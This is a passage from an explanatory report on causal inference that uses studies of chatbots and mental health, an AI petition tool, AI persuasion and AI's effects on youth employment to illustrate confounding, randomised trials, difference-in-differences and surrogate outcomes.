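| Poorer | 500 | 150 (30%) | 4,500 | 1,125 (25%) |
| Everyone | 2,500 | 450 (18%) | 7,500 | 1,425 (19%) |

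The chatbot has caused 125 cases of depression, and its users still look slightly healthier than everyone else.

Perlis and colleagues adjusted for income and education, so this mistake doesn't apply to their main result. But wealth and job security are harder to measure, and differences in either could still bias the estimate up or down. Anyone who calls the 30% figure an upper limit is assuming that all the remaining confounding exaggerates the harm.

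### Shared shocks and public attention

A shared shock is an event that confounds the link between AI use and mental health by changing both. Someone who loses a job may spend all day writing applications with a chatbot and become depressed about being unemployed. An event that affects only one of the two is not a confounder. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people in Folk and Dunn's study tended to feel less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain that study's results.

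Slow social trends can also distort comparisons between years. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague analysed audio recordings of more than 2,000 people and found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of 28% before ChatGPT was released. A graph starting in 2022 could show conversation falling as chatbot use rose, but to estimate the effect of chatbots, we would need to know how much conversation would have fallen without them.

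Recorded harm can also rise because people start looking for it. Suppose a clinic treats 50 heavy chatbot users every year, and staff ask one patient in five about AI. They record about ten cases. After a series of newspaper stories, they ask four patients in five and record about 40, although the patients have not changed. This problem can distort studies that rely on psychiatric records, as can changes in how doctors diagnose.

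The American survey is less exposed because it asked everyone the same questions about symptoms, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed them. Media coverage could still affect how people describe their mood or their AI use, but the newspaper articles Perlis and colleagues cite on chatbots, delusions and suicide date from August 2025, more than two months after the survey closed.

### Adjusting for too much

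Although there are many possible confounders, adjusting for every available variable can mean adjusting for a mediator, such as lost sleep, which removes part of the harm from the estimate.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the companion chatbot platform Character.AI, shows how hard it is to keep social factors from distorting the link between AI use and harm. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for time spent with people, the association between chatbot engagement and well-being was no longer statistically significant.

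If a chatbot reduces the time its users spend with people, the lost time is part of the harm, so that last result wouldn't show that a company's chatbot is harmless. The remaining association was no longer significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. For the intensity of chatbot use, the standardised estimate was −0.06, and the part that ran through in-person contact was about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues write that reduced contact mainly explains the association, but on these figures contact accounts for only about a quarter of it.

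In-person contact may instead be a confounder, in which case adjusting for it would be right. The study measured both contact and chatbot engagement at the second survey, so perhaps people with little company turned to chatbots. A randomised experiment gives some support to the view that contact is a mediator, at least for ChatGPT. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people who gave up AI for two weeks had more contact with others.

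Both readings may be correct. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle, in which people with few social ties use companions intensely and then lose more of their remaining social contact. In that case, a person's social contact in January is a confounder for her chatbot use in February, and her social contact in March is a mediator. A sensible analyst would adjust for social contact in January but not in March, which requires measuring it in both months.

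Any effect disappears if an analyst holds enough of its steps constant. A reader makes this point in a comment under *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a blog post about the assumptions behind causal methods. The reader notes that spending money on Amazon has no effect on your bank balance if you control for the payment that Amazon sends to your bank.

### Vulnerable people

Suppose researchers find that heavy chatbot use is associated with depression only among lonely people. Loneliness could be an effect modifier, meaning that the chatbot might harm lonely people and leave everyone else unaffected. People often conclude instead that loneliness must explain the association, as it would in the first invented population, where lonely people had a 30% risk whether or not they used a chatbot.

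In a variant of this example, the 10,000 people and their pattern of use stay the same, but lonely people have a 25% risk of depression without the chatbot and a 40% risk with it. Everyone else has a 10% risk either way.

| Group | Depressed users | Depressed non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely | 320 of 800 (40%) | 300 of 1,200 (25%) |
| Not lonely | 80 of 800 (10%) | 720 of 7,200 (10%) |
| Everyone | 400 of 1,600 (25%) | 1,020 of 8,400 (12.1%) |

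Loneliness is now both a confounder and an effect modifier. The gap between users and non-users is 12.9 percentage points. Without the chatbot, 280 of the 1,600 users (17.5%) would still have been depressed. The chatbot therefore accounts for 7.5 points of the gap, and confounding accounts for the other 5.4. Someone who attributed the whole gap to loneliness would overlook the 120 people whom the chatbot made depressed.

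Researchers can test whether loneliness is only a confounder or an effect modifier by comparing depression in lonely users and lonely non-users, after accounting for the other confounders. The two groups should be equally depressed if loneliness is only a confounder, but a gap should remain if it is an effect modifier.

Studies so far disagree about how isolation changes the effect of chatbots on loneliness, and whether that effect is harmful. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human ties. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, found that chatbot support predicted lower loneliness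 most strongly among students who already had good support from people. Chatbot support also predicted more social anxiety, and through it more loneliness, but less so among the well-supported students. Isolated people therefore seem to gain most in one study and least in the other. The participants and measures differed, and neither study randomly assigned chatbot use, so it is too early to say whether chatbots are good or bad for lonely people.

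### Are social factors "the real cause"?

A harm to a user can need both a vulnerable person and a chatbot, so evidence that isolation, poverty or illness contributed doesn't establish that the same harm would have happened without the chatbot. Defenders of a product may be making that factual claim when they call one of these factors the real cause, and in some cases they will be right.

The 120 people in the last example became depressed because they were both lonely and using the chatbot. If nobody had used it, there would have been 120 fewer cases. If nobody had been lonely, there would have been 420 fewer, assuming the lonely people would then have had the same 10% risk as everyone else. Removing both causes would also have prevented 420 cases, not 540, because the same 120 people are in both counts. Those 120 cases can't be divided into a share due to loneliness and a share due to the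 chatbot, since removing either cause would have prevented all of them.

Loneliness accounts for more cases of depression in this example, so a government able to reduce it would do more good than one that restricted the chatbot. A company can't cure its users' loneliness, but it can change its chatbot. If it could make the chatbot safe for lonely people, it would prevent 120 cases of depression.

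## What can trials and staggered releases establish?

Researchers can adjust for a confounder such as loneliness only if they have identified it and measured it. Random assignment removes that requirement. If researchers decide by coin flip who uses a chatbot, lonely people are as likely to land in one group as in the other. So are people with debts or a history of depression, even if nobody asks about these things.

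### Why random assignment works

Write A = 1 for people who use the chatbot and A = 0 for people who don't. The gap in outcomes between them always splits into two parts:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The first part is the average effect on users. The part in brackets is confounding, the gap that would have existed even if nobody had used the chatbot. In the previous section's example of a chatbot that harmed only lonely people, the two parts were 7.5 and 5.4 percentage points. When a coin flip determines who uses the chatbot, A is unrelated to Y(0), so the confounding is zero on average.

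Chance can still put more lonely people in one group. If a fifth of participants are lonely, two groups of 100 will typically differ by about six percentage points in their share of lonely people, and two groups of 10,000 by about half a point. A confidence interval accounts for these chance differences, but not for people dropping out, which can make the groups different again. Random assignment also protects only the comparison between the groups that were randomly assigned.

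### A trial without a chatbot-free group

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed the trial, and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, or arms. Each arm combined a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). A participant given a personal prompt might, for example, ask for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for.

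Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The table shows estimated differences in final scores, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent chatting.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open-ended | Each standard deviation of extra daily chat |
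| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.032 | +0.034 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | −0.058 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | −0.030 | +0.040 |

All of these numbers are small and probably less certain than the published p-values suggest. The regression behind them lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom (the independent pieces of information left for estimating error), which is what it would have if every person appeared in five rows (981 × 5 = 4,905, minus nine estimated coefficients). If the rows repeat the same final scores, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. After correcting for this, the differences in loneliness between arms would not be significant, but the difference in dependence between the engaging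 voice and text still would be. A separate analysis of the weekly scores, which accounts for repeated measurements, found no significant differences between arms.

The trial also can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because participants in every arm used ChatGPT. Across all arms, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, and contact with other people also fell. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

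Adjusting for time spent chatting is also a problem, because that time may be a mediator, meaning that voice or text affects the outcome partly by changing how long people chat. Participants chatted for an average of 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The adjustment also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes may be keener on chatbots than someone who talks to one for six minutes. A company choosing between voice and text would want the unadjusted comparison.

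### How long people choose to chat

Participants who chatted more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Nobody was assigned to chat for longer than the five-minute minimum, so this finding is observational even though it comes from a trial, and all the problems of the previous section apply to it. One of the paper's headings nevertheless uses the causal word "impacts" for the link between daily use and loneliness.

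OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants with less social contact at the start chatted slightly longer (a correlation of −0.09). Those who chatted longer then tended to lose more contact (−0.217). Adjusting for contact at the start wouldn't remove confounding by events during the trial, such as a breakup.

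In the same paper, Phang and colleagues used a language model to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, in nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice at random, there was no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these cues. The difference in ordinary use probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, not because talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. Random assignment removes this kind of self-selection.

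### A trial with a control group

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants did their assigned activity for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. In total, 155 people finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

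The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a broad measure of satisfaction with relationships and daily life) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. This is evidence against large effects, but not against small ones. With about 77 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the gap in depression scores between daily AI users and people who never used AI was about a sixth of a standard deviation. A trial of this size would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a difference that small.

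The groups differed significantly on one measure. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. Chatting might have made people more sociable, or left them wanting something the chatbot couldn't give them. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers made eighteen comparisons across five measures and several surveys, so we would expect about one significant result even if the chatbot had no effect.

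Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 who had played word games. So the average participant didn't find Replika hard to give up, though a few people could still have become strongly attached to it.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another result. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a larger, mostly positive effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). They describe this as a possible mechanism for chatbots' effects on social life. But they didn't randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People who enjoyed the chatbot may have been inclined both to see it as humanlike and to credit it with improving their relationships.

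The trial's result is also relative to word games, and a different comparison could give a different result. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, one study found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. A chatbot's effect on loneliness in a population would therefore depend on whether it replaces watching videos or talking to other people.

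### Difference-in-differences

Without a trial, researchers can sometimes estimate a tool's effects by comparing places that got it at different times. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, using an OpenAI model. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access about eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this delay and 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 to estimate the tool's effects.

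Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the early countries with the change in Australia over the same period. Here is how it works with invented figures for the share of petitions that receive a comment:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early countries | 36% | 32% | −4 points |
| Australia | 34% | 32.5% | −1.5 points |

The estimated effect is −4 − (−1.5) = −2.5 points. Someone who looked only at the early countries would attribute the whole four-point drop to the tool, although Australia's figures suggest that 1.5 of those points would have been lost without the tool. Comparing the countries only after the release would show a gap of half a point, because the early countries started ahead.

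In general:

effect = (early countries after − early countries before) − (Australia after − Australia before)

Subtracting each country's own past removes lasting differences between countries. Subtracting Australia's change removes whatever happened everywhere, such as a worldwide fall in interest in petitions. With many weeks of data, a regression does both at once:

Y(c,t) = α(c) + λ(t) + β × Treated(c,t) + error

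Y(c,t) is the outcome in country c in week t. α(c) is a constant for each country and λ(t) is a constant for each week. Treated is 1 if the country had the tool that week and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of access.

### Parallel trends

The method depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which says that without the tool the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups:

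E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | early] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | Australia]

The countries can have different levels of the outcome, but without the tool those levels would have to follow parallel trends. This requirement is weaker than exchangeability, and nobody can check it directly because the early countries already had the tool that autumn.

Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the tool was introduced. Corpus and colleagues found parallel trends for both the style of petitions and their success. The trends were not parallel for the number of people writing petitions, so the team dropped the method for that outcome and used past data to forecast participation without the tool. Actual participation stayed within the forecast's margin of error.

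Similar trends in the past don't guarantee similar trends later, and the main analysis has only one control country, Australia. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks after the tool's full launch elsewhere. If the referendum changed how Australians wrote or supported petitions that autumn, part of the estimated effect of AI would actually be due to the referendum. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries chosen to resemble the early ones. This helps, but the countries they added, New Zealand and India, had failed the test for similar earlier trends. Using more late countries would have made a local event much less of a worry.

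### What the petition tool changed

The tool clearly changed the writing. The median petition grew by 53.6 words (95% confidence interval 47.1 to 60.2), from about 110. The text became about one and a half school grades harder to read, and its vocabulary became more varied. Petitions also became more alike. The average similarity between petitions from the same week and country rose by 23%, based on lists of numbers that a language model produced to represent each text's meaning.

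Petitions didn't become more successful. The share with at least one comment within 30 days changed by −2.51 percentage points, with an interval from −6.36 to 1.34. This estimate is too uncertain to show that the tool did damage, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, since the interval excludes gains above 1.34 points.

These are the effects of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. The researchers couldn't reliably tell which petitions people had written with AI, but they estimate that more than half of those written with access came from the tool. If the tool affected only those petitions, its effect on them would be a little less than twice the effect of access. Australians could also use ChatGPT throughout, so the study measures what a built-in tool adds when people already have access to chatbots.

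The study's evidence from people who wrote two petitions is weaker. Among those who got access between their first and second petitions, the odds of receiving a comment fell by 25%. But the odds also fell by 34% among people who had access both times and by about 17% among people who had no access either time. Chance could easily produce the difference between the 25% and 17% declines. Part of the general decline is regression to the mean, since a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually good first one.

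### The surrogate problem

Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with richer vocabulary and more complex sentences tended to do better. An analyst who knew this and saw how the tool changed the text would have predicted more successful petitions. Independent ratings would have strengthened that prediction, because raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be much better written and more persuasive (by 0.96 and 0.86 standard deviations). These text features and ratings are surrogate outcomes, which are easily measured intermediate results used in place of the result that matters. They were good surrogates, but they predicted the wrong direction of change in petitions' success.

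In an invented example of this, half of 1,000 petitions come from committed writers, who send their petition to everyone they know. Half of those petitions get a comment. The other 500 come from people who post a petition and forget about it, and a fifth of those get a comment. Length itself doesn't affect whether a petition gets a comment, but 80% of committed writers write long petitions and only 20% of the others do.

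- Of the 500 long petitions, 220 get a comment (44%).
- Of the 500 short petitions, 130 get a comment (26%).

A petition's length is an excellent predictor of whether it will get a comment. Once a tool makes every petition long, length no longer predicts anything. The old pattern predicts that 44% will get a comment, but the true figure stays at 35% because the tool hasn't made anyone more committed.

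Something similar seems to have happened at Change.org, where the link between these features and success weakened or reversed after the tool arrived. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who let AI write a petition may feel less ownership of it and so share it less. They also suggest that the new text may be polished but less specific, or that readers may distrust writing that looks like AI, although Change.org gave them no sign that AI might be involved. The data don't show which explanation is right.

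For a surrogate to be reliable, changing it has to change the real outcome, and the system must not affect that outcome in any other way. A strong correlation in old data does not establish either condition. Most trials in research on harm measure surrogates. For example, nobody yet knows how often a slightly higher score for emotional dependence after 28 days leads to illness. Uplift studies in biology measure performance on safe tasks, not attacks.

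### From persuasion to elections

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with experienced human persuaders. One of its studies recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI also raised donations to charity by between 16.6 and 26.0 points relative to a control group, compared with an estimated 6.6 points for the canvassers.

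This is strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do at the end of a written conversation. The donations strengthen it because giving money is an action, not just an answer to a question. The comparison with humans is more limited because canvassers are used to talking to people and may be less persuasive in writing.

Participants also rated their conversation partner on seven possible reasons for giving, such as emotional appeal and information about what a donation achieves. AI scored higher on all seven. These ratings don't show which reasons raised the donations. To find out, the researchers would have to vary them separately, for example by randomly assigning some people to an AI that provided no information about the charity's results.

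None of these trials measured an election result. They also leave out several steps between a changed attitude and a changed result. Voters have to choose to hold such a conversation when they could close the window. The change has to last until polling day and affect whether or how they vote. Rival campaigns can use the same technology, and their efforts may partly cancel out. An attitude is probably a better surrogate for a vote than length is for a petition's success, because it is closer to the decision, but multiplying 5.9 points by the number of voters would still give a meaningless forecast.

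### The Facebook precedent

Facebook's early growth shows how much a staggered release can reveal about a harm. According to the American Economic Association, Facebook reached some American colleges before others between 2004 and its general release in 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the arrival dates with surveys of students' health in a difference-in-differences analysis and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. They think unfavourable comparisons with other students were the likely reason. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports that depression became 7% more likely and anxiety 20% more likely among students with an account. But the study compared colleges that had access to Facebook with colleges that did not, so its estimates include any effect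 on students who never joined. Because the result concerns students using a new website twenty years ago, it is more useful as a guide to studying chatbots than as evidence of their effects.

### Small doses and willing participants

Both chatbot trials lasted less than a month, and most people in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day. But Phang and colleagues found that a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations on ChatGPT. If one user in a hundred came to serious harm, each arm of the trial, with an average of 109 people, would contain about one such person, too few to noticeably change the average score.

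The participants were paid volunteers from online research panels, who may react very differently from people who open a companion app because they have nobody else to talk to. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. More than 60% of those enrolled also failed to finish or to meet the study's rules, for example by missing daily tasks or using the wrong mode of chat. If people who felt worse with one kind of chatbot were more likely to leave, that chatbot would look safer than it was.

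Researchers can't ethically fix this by assigning lonely teenagers to spend hours a day with a chatbot that might harm them. Asking existing users to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did, is easier to justify. Phang and colleagues believe platforms should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them opt out. That protection is reasonable, but it means the participants will again be volunteers.

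### Releases designed to be studied

Developers could learn much more from releases they already plan to make. Change.org chose its early countries for its own reasons, which left researchers with one good control. If a company instead randomized the order in which 40 regions got a new product, the early and late regions would be alike on average, and an event in one region would have little effect on the comparison. Assigning whole regions would also let researchers measure effects on non-users, as Facebook's college-by-college rollout did.

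For a new feature, a company could draw lots among accounts. Suppose it offers a voice companion to a random half of its users. In that half, 30% come to use a voice companion, compared with 10% in the other half, who find one elsewhere. A year later, 26.2% of the first half have moderate depression, compared with 26.0% of the second. The offer raised depression by 0.2 points and use by 20 points, so the effect on people who used a companion because of the offer is:

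0.2 / 0.20 = 1 percentage point

This calculation assumes that the offer affects depression only through use and doesn't discourage anyone from using a companion. It avoids comparing people who chose to use a companion with people who didn't. The company would need to follow about 760,000 people in each half to detect a difference of 0.2 points reliably, by the sample-size formula used earlier. No university could recruit that many, but ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025.

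Many companies already run experiments of this kind to see which version of a product people use more. Change.org tested its writing tool for 26 weeks before the full launch, but Corpus and colleagues had to discard that period because they didn't know which users had access. If the company assigned access at random, a list of who had it would have allowed a better comparison than the one with Australia. A developer could give such a list to independent researchers under privacy rules, keep the model unchanged during the study, and publish in advance which outcomes the researchers will examine. Those outcomes should include the harm itself where possible, such as diagnoses or hospital visits, not only minutes of use.

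A delayed release is also easier to defend than an experiment that exposes people to a suspected harm. An ordinary release exposes everyone to the risk at once, while a delay means that some people face it later and the company can stop if the early results are bad. Participants may still need to consent before researchers question them or look at their health records. If the product is useful, the people who wait miss out on its benefits in the meantime, and a company with competitors may not want to delay.

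The comparison ended once Australia had the tool, so an eleven-week delay can't reveal a harm that takes a year to develop. A lottery over one company's release also can't measure the effect of chatbots as a whole while rival products are on sale. That would have required competing companies to delay their releases together, before most people had access.

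## Is AI reducing employment among young workers?

Employers chose when to adopt generative AI, so economists have no lottery or staggered release to study. Most instead compare occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little. Payroll records show that employment among young workers has lagged in the occupations AI could affect most, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

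### What the payroll records show

The best-known comparison comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up.

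Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Even in the most exposed quintile it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

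By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared with the new 19%. That regression still points to a decline, but since the team improved its data processing, the results have become more sensitive to the details of the analysis.

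The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not from young workers leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. If AI is responsible, most of the people it harmed were never hired. Base pay differs little between more and less exposed occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The size of the gap may not apply to the whole country, partly because the sample overrepresents large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell 13.2 percentage points behind that of young workers in the least exposed. In the survey, it fell 2.2 points behind (with a range from 5.5 behind to 1.1 ahead). The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial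 services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but run in opposite directions for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy. The evidence for a decline in white-collar industries is much stronger than the evidence for the 19% figure nationwide.

### Exposure is not use

The study's main exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had a language model judge which tasks a person could finish in half the time or less with generative AI. The scores describe what AI could do, not how much people use it, so a bookkeeper whose employer bans chatbots gets the same score as one who uses them all day. A high score also doesn't mean employers will need fewer people, since faster work can make a service cheaper and increase demand for it.

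A Brookings review notes that several clerical occupations rank high on AI exposure but low on actual AI use, and that exposure measures disagree with each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures and got similar results, with young people's employment in the most exposed quintile down by 10 to 13%. That makes it less likely that the pattern depends on the choice of measure. But if all of these measures mainly identify office work, switching between them can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in office work since 2022.

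### A gap is not a count of lost jobs

About 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. For every 1,000 young workers, the changes look like this:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More exposed occupations | 570 | 507 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

At least three different worlds fit these figures:

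- AI removed 120 jobs. Without it, employment in the exposed occupations would have grown by 10%, to 627.
- AI removed no jobs but moved about 51 people. Without it, both groups would have shrunk by 2%, to 559 and 421.
- AI had no effect, and the exposed occupations did worse for another reason.

All three have a gap of 19%. The second involves interference, because people who can't get exposed jobs take other ones, which raises employment in the comparison group. Some may also have found work at firms outside the sample, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues name as a particular concern.

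### Four explanations and their predictions

Economists have proposed three main explanations other than AI for weaker employment among young workers: higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic hiring boom, and remote work. In their simplest forms, the four explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Age | Occupations | Firms that adopt AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
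| Interest rates | Hiring falls from early 2022 and recovers some time after rates fall | Hiring falls at all ages, but the youngest group shrinks most | Those in industries sensitive to borrowing costs | No extra decline |
| End of the hiring boom | Employment falls back to its earlier path, then stops falling | Recent recruits, many of them young | Those that grew fastest in the pandemic | No extra decline |
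| Remote work | The decline starts after 2020 and levels off as habits settle | Juniors lose ground to seniors | Those that people can do from home | No extra decline among firms with similar remote work |
| AI | The decline starts after late 2022 and grows as AI improves and spreads | Juniors, if AI does their tasks best | Those where AI replaces work more than it assists | Less junior hiring than at similar firms without AI |

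More than one of these explanations can be true, and their relative importance may have changed since 2022.

### Interest rates

The timing of the first decline is the best evidence that AI did not cause it. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed more than 238 million American job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone with the data can check the dates of the decline.

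A hiring freeze reduces employment with a delay, as people leave and nobody replaces them. By June 2023, almost half of the decline in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*.

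Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring slowdown would seem to affect only young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups keep their size because younger workers age into them.

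The slowdown could produce the gap in the payroll data only if it were also worse in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that it was, and they attribute this to borrowing costs. They consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to interest rates. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile and under 2% in the least exposed.

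Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap barely changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. In a regression on firms with records since 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell 17.9 percentage points behind that in the least exposed, or 17.8 points with the adjustment. But they acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies or banks.

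Their reply about timing is stronger, because the gap kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations with few graduates. In these groups, exposed and less exposed occupations rely on new recruits to a more similar degree, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Still, slow hiring can outlast the interest rate rises that helped cause it, and hiring rates have fallen at all ages and levels of exposure.

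The dispute has changed the proposed timing of AI's effects. ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) reports that in February the Stanford team widened its estimate of when meaningful effects began, from 2022 to a range reaching 2024. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's review *What is really happening to jobs?* says that once the team added controls, the decline among entry-level workers wasn't notable until 2024. An effect that began in 2024 would fit the spread of AI much better, but other causes would then have to explain the fall in hiring in 2022.

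### The end of the pandemic boom

Payroll records from before 2022 support part of the hiring-boom explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by about November 2022. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, which wouldn't happen if the fall were only a correction of the boom.

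Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms, the usual example of companies that hired too many people, makes the gap only slightly smaller.

Like difference-in-differences, this comparison can isolate AI's effect only if exposed and less exposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. But they moved apart by 13 points during the boom, before generative AI was widely used, so something other than AI could also have caused some of the later 17-point change.

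### Remote work

Managers find it harder to supervise and train remote workers, which makes beginners a worse investment. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of AI exposure have partly been measuring this effect of remote work. They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measure remote work by the share of an occupation's advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some remote work.

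The occupations most exposed to remote work are largely the same ones most exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom. The table shows how many percentage points the junior share of new hires fell for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
| --- | --- | --- |
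| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

Once exposure to remote work and exposure to AI are in the same regression, most of the apparent AI effect disappears. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs later shifted about one percentage point further away from juniors than other firms whose occupations were similarly exposed to both remote work and AI.

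Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion from unemployment figures. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*, they attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work.

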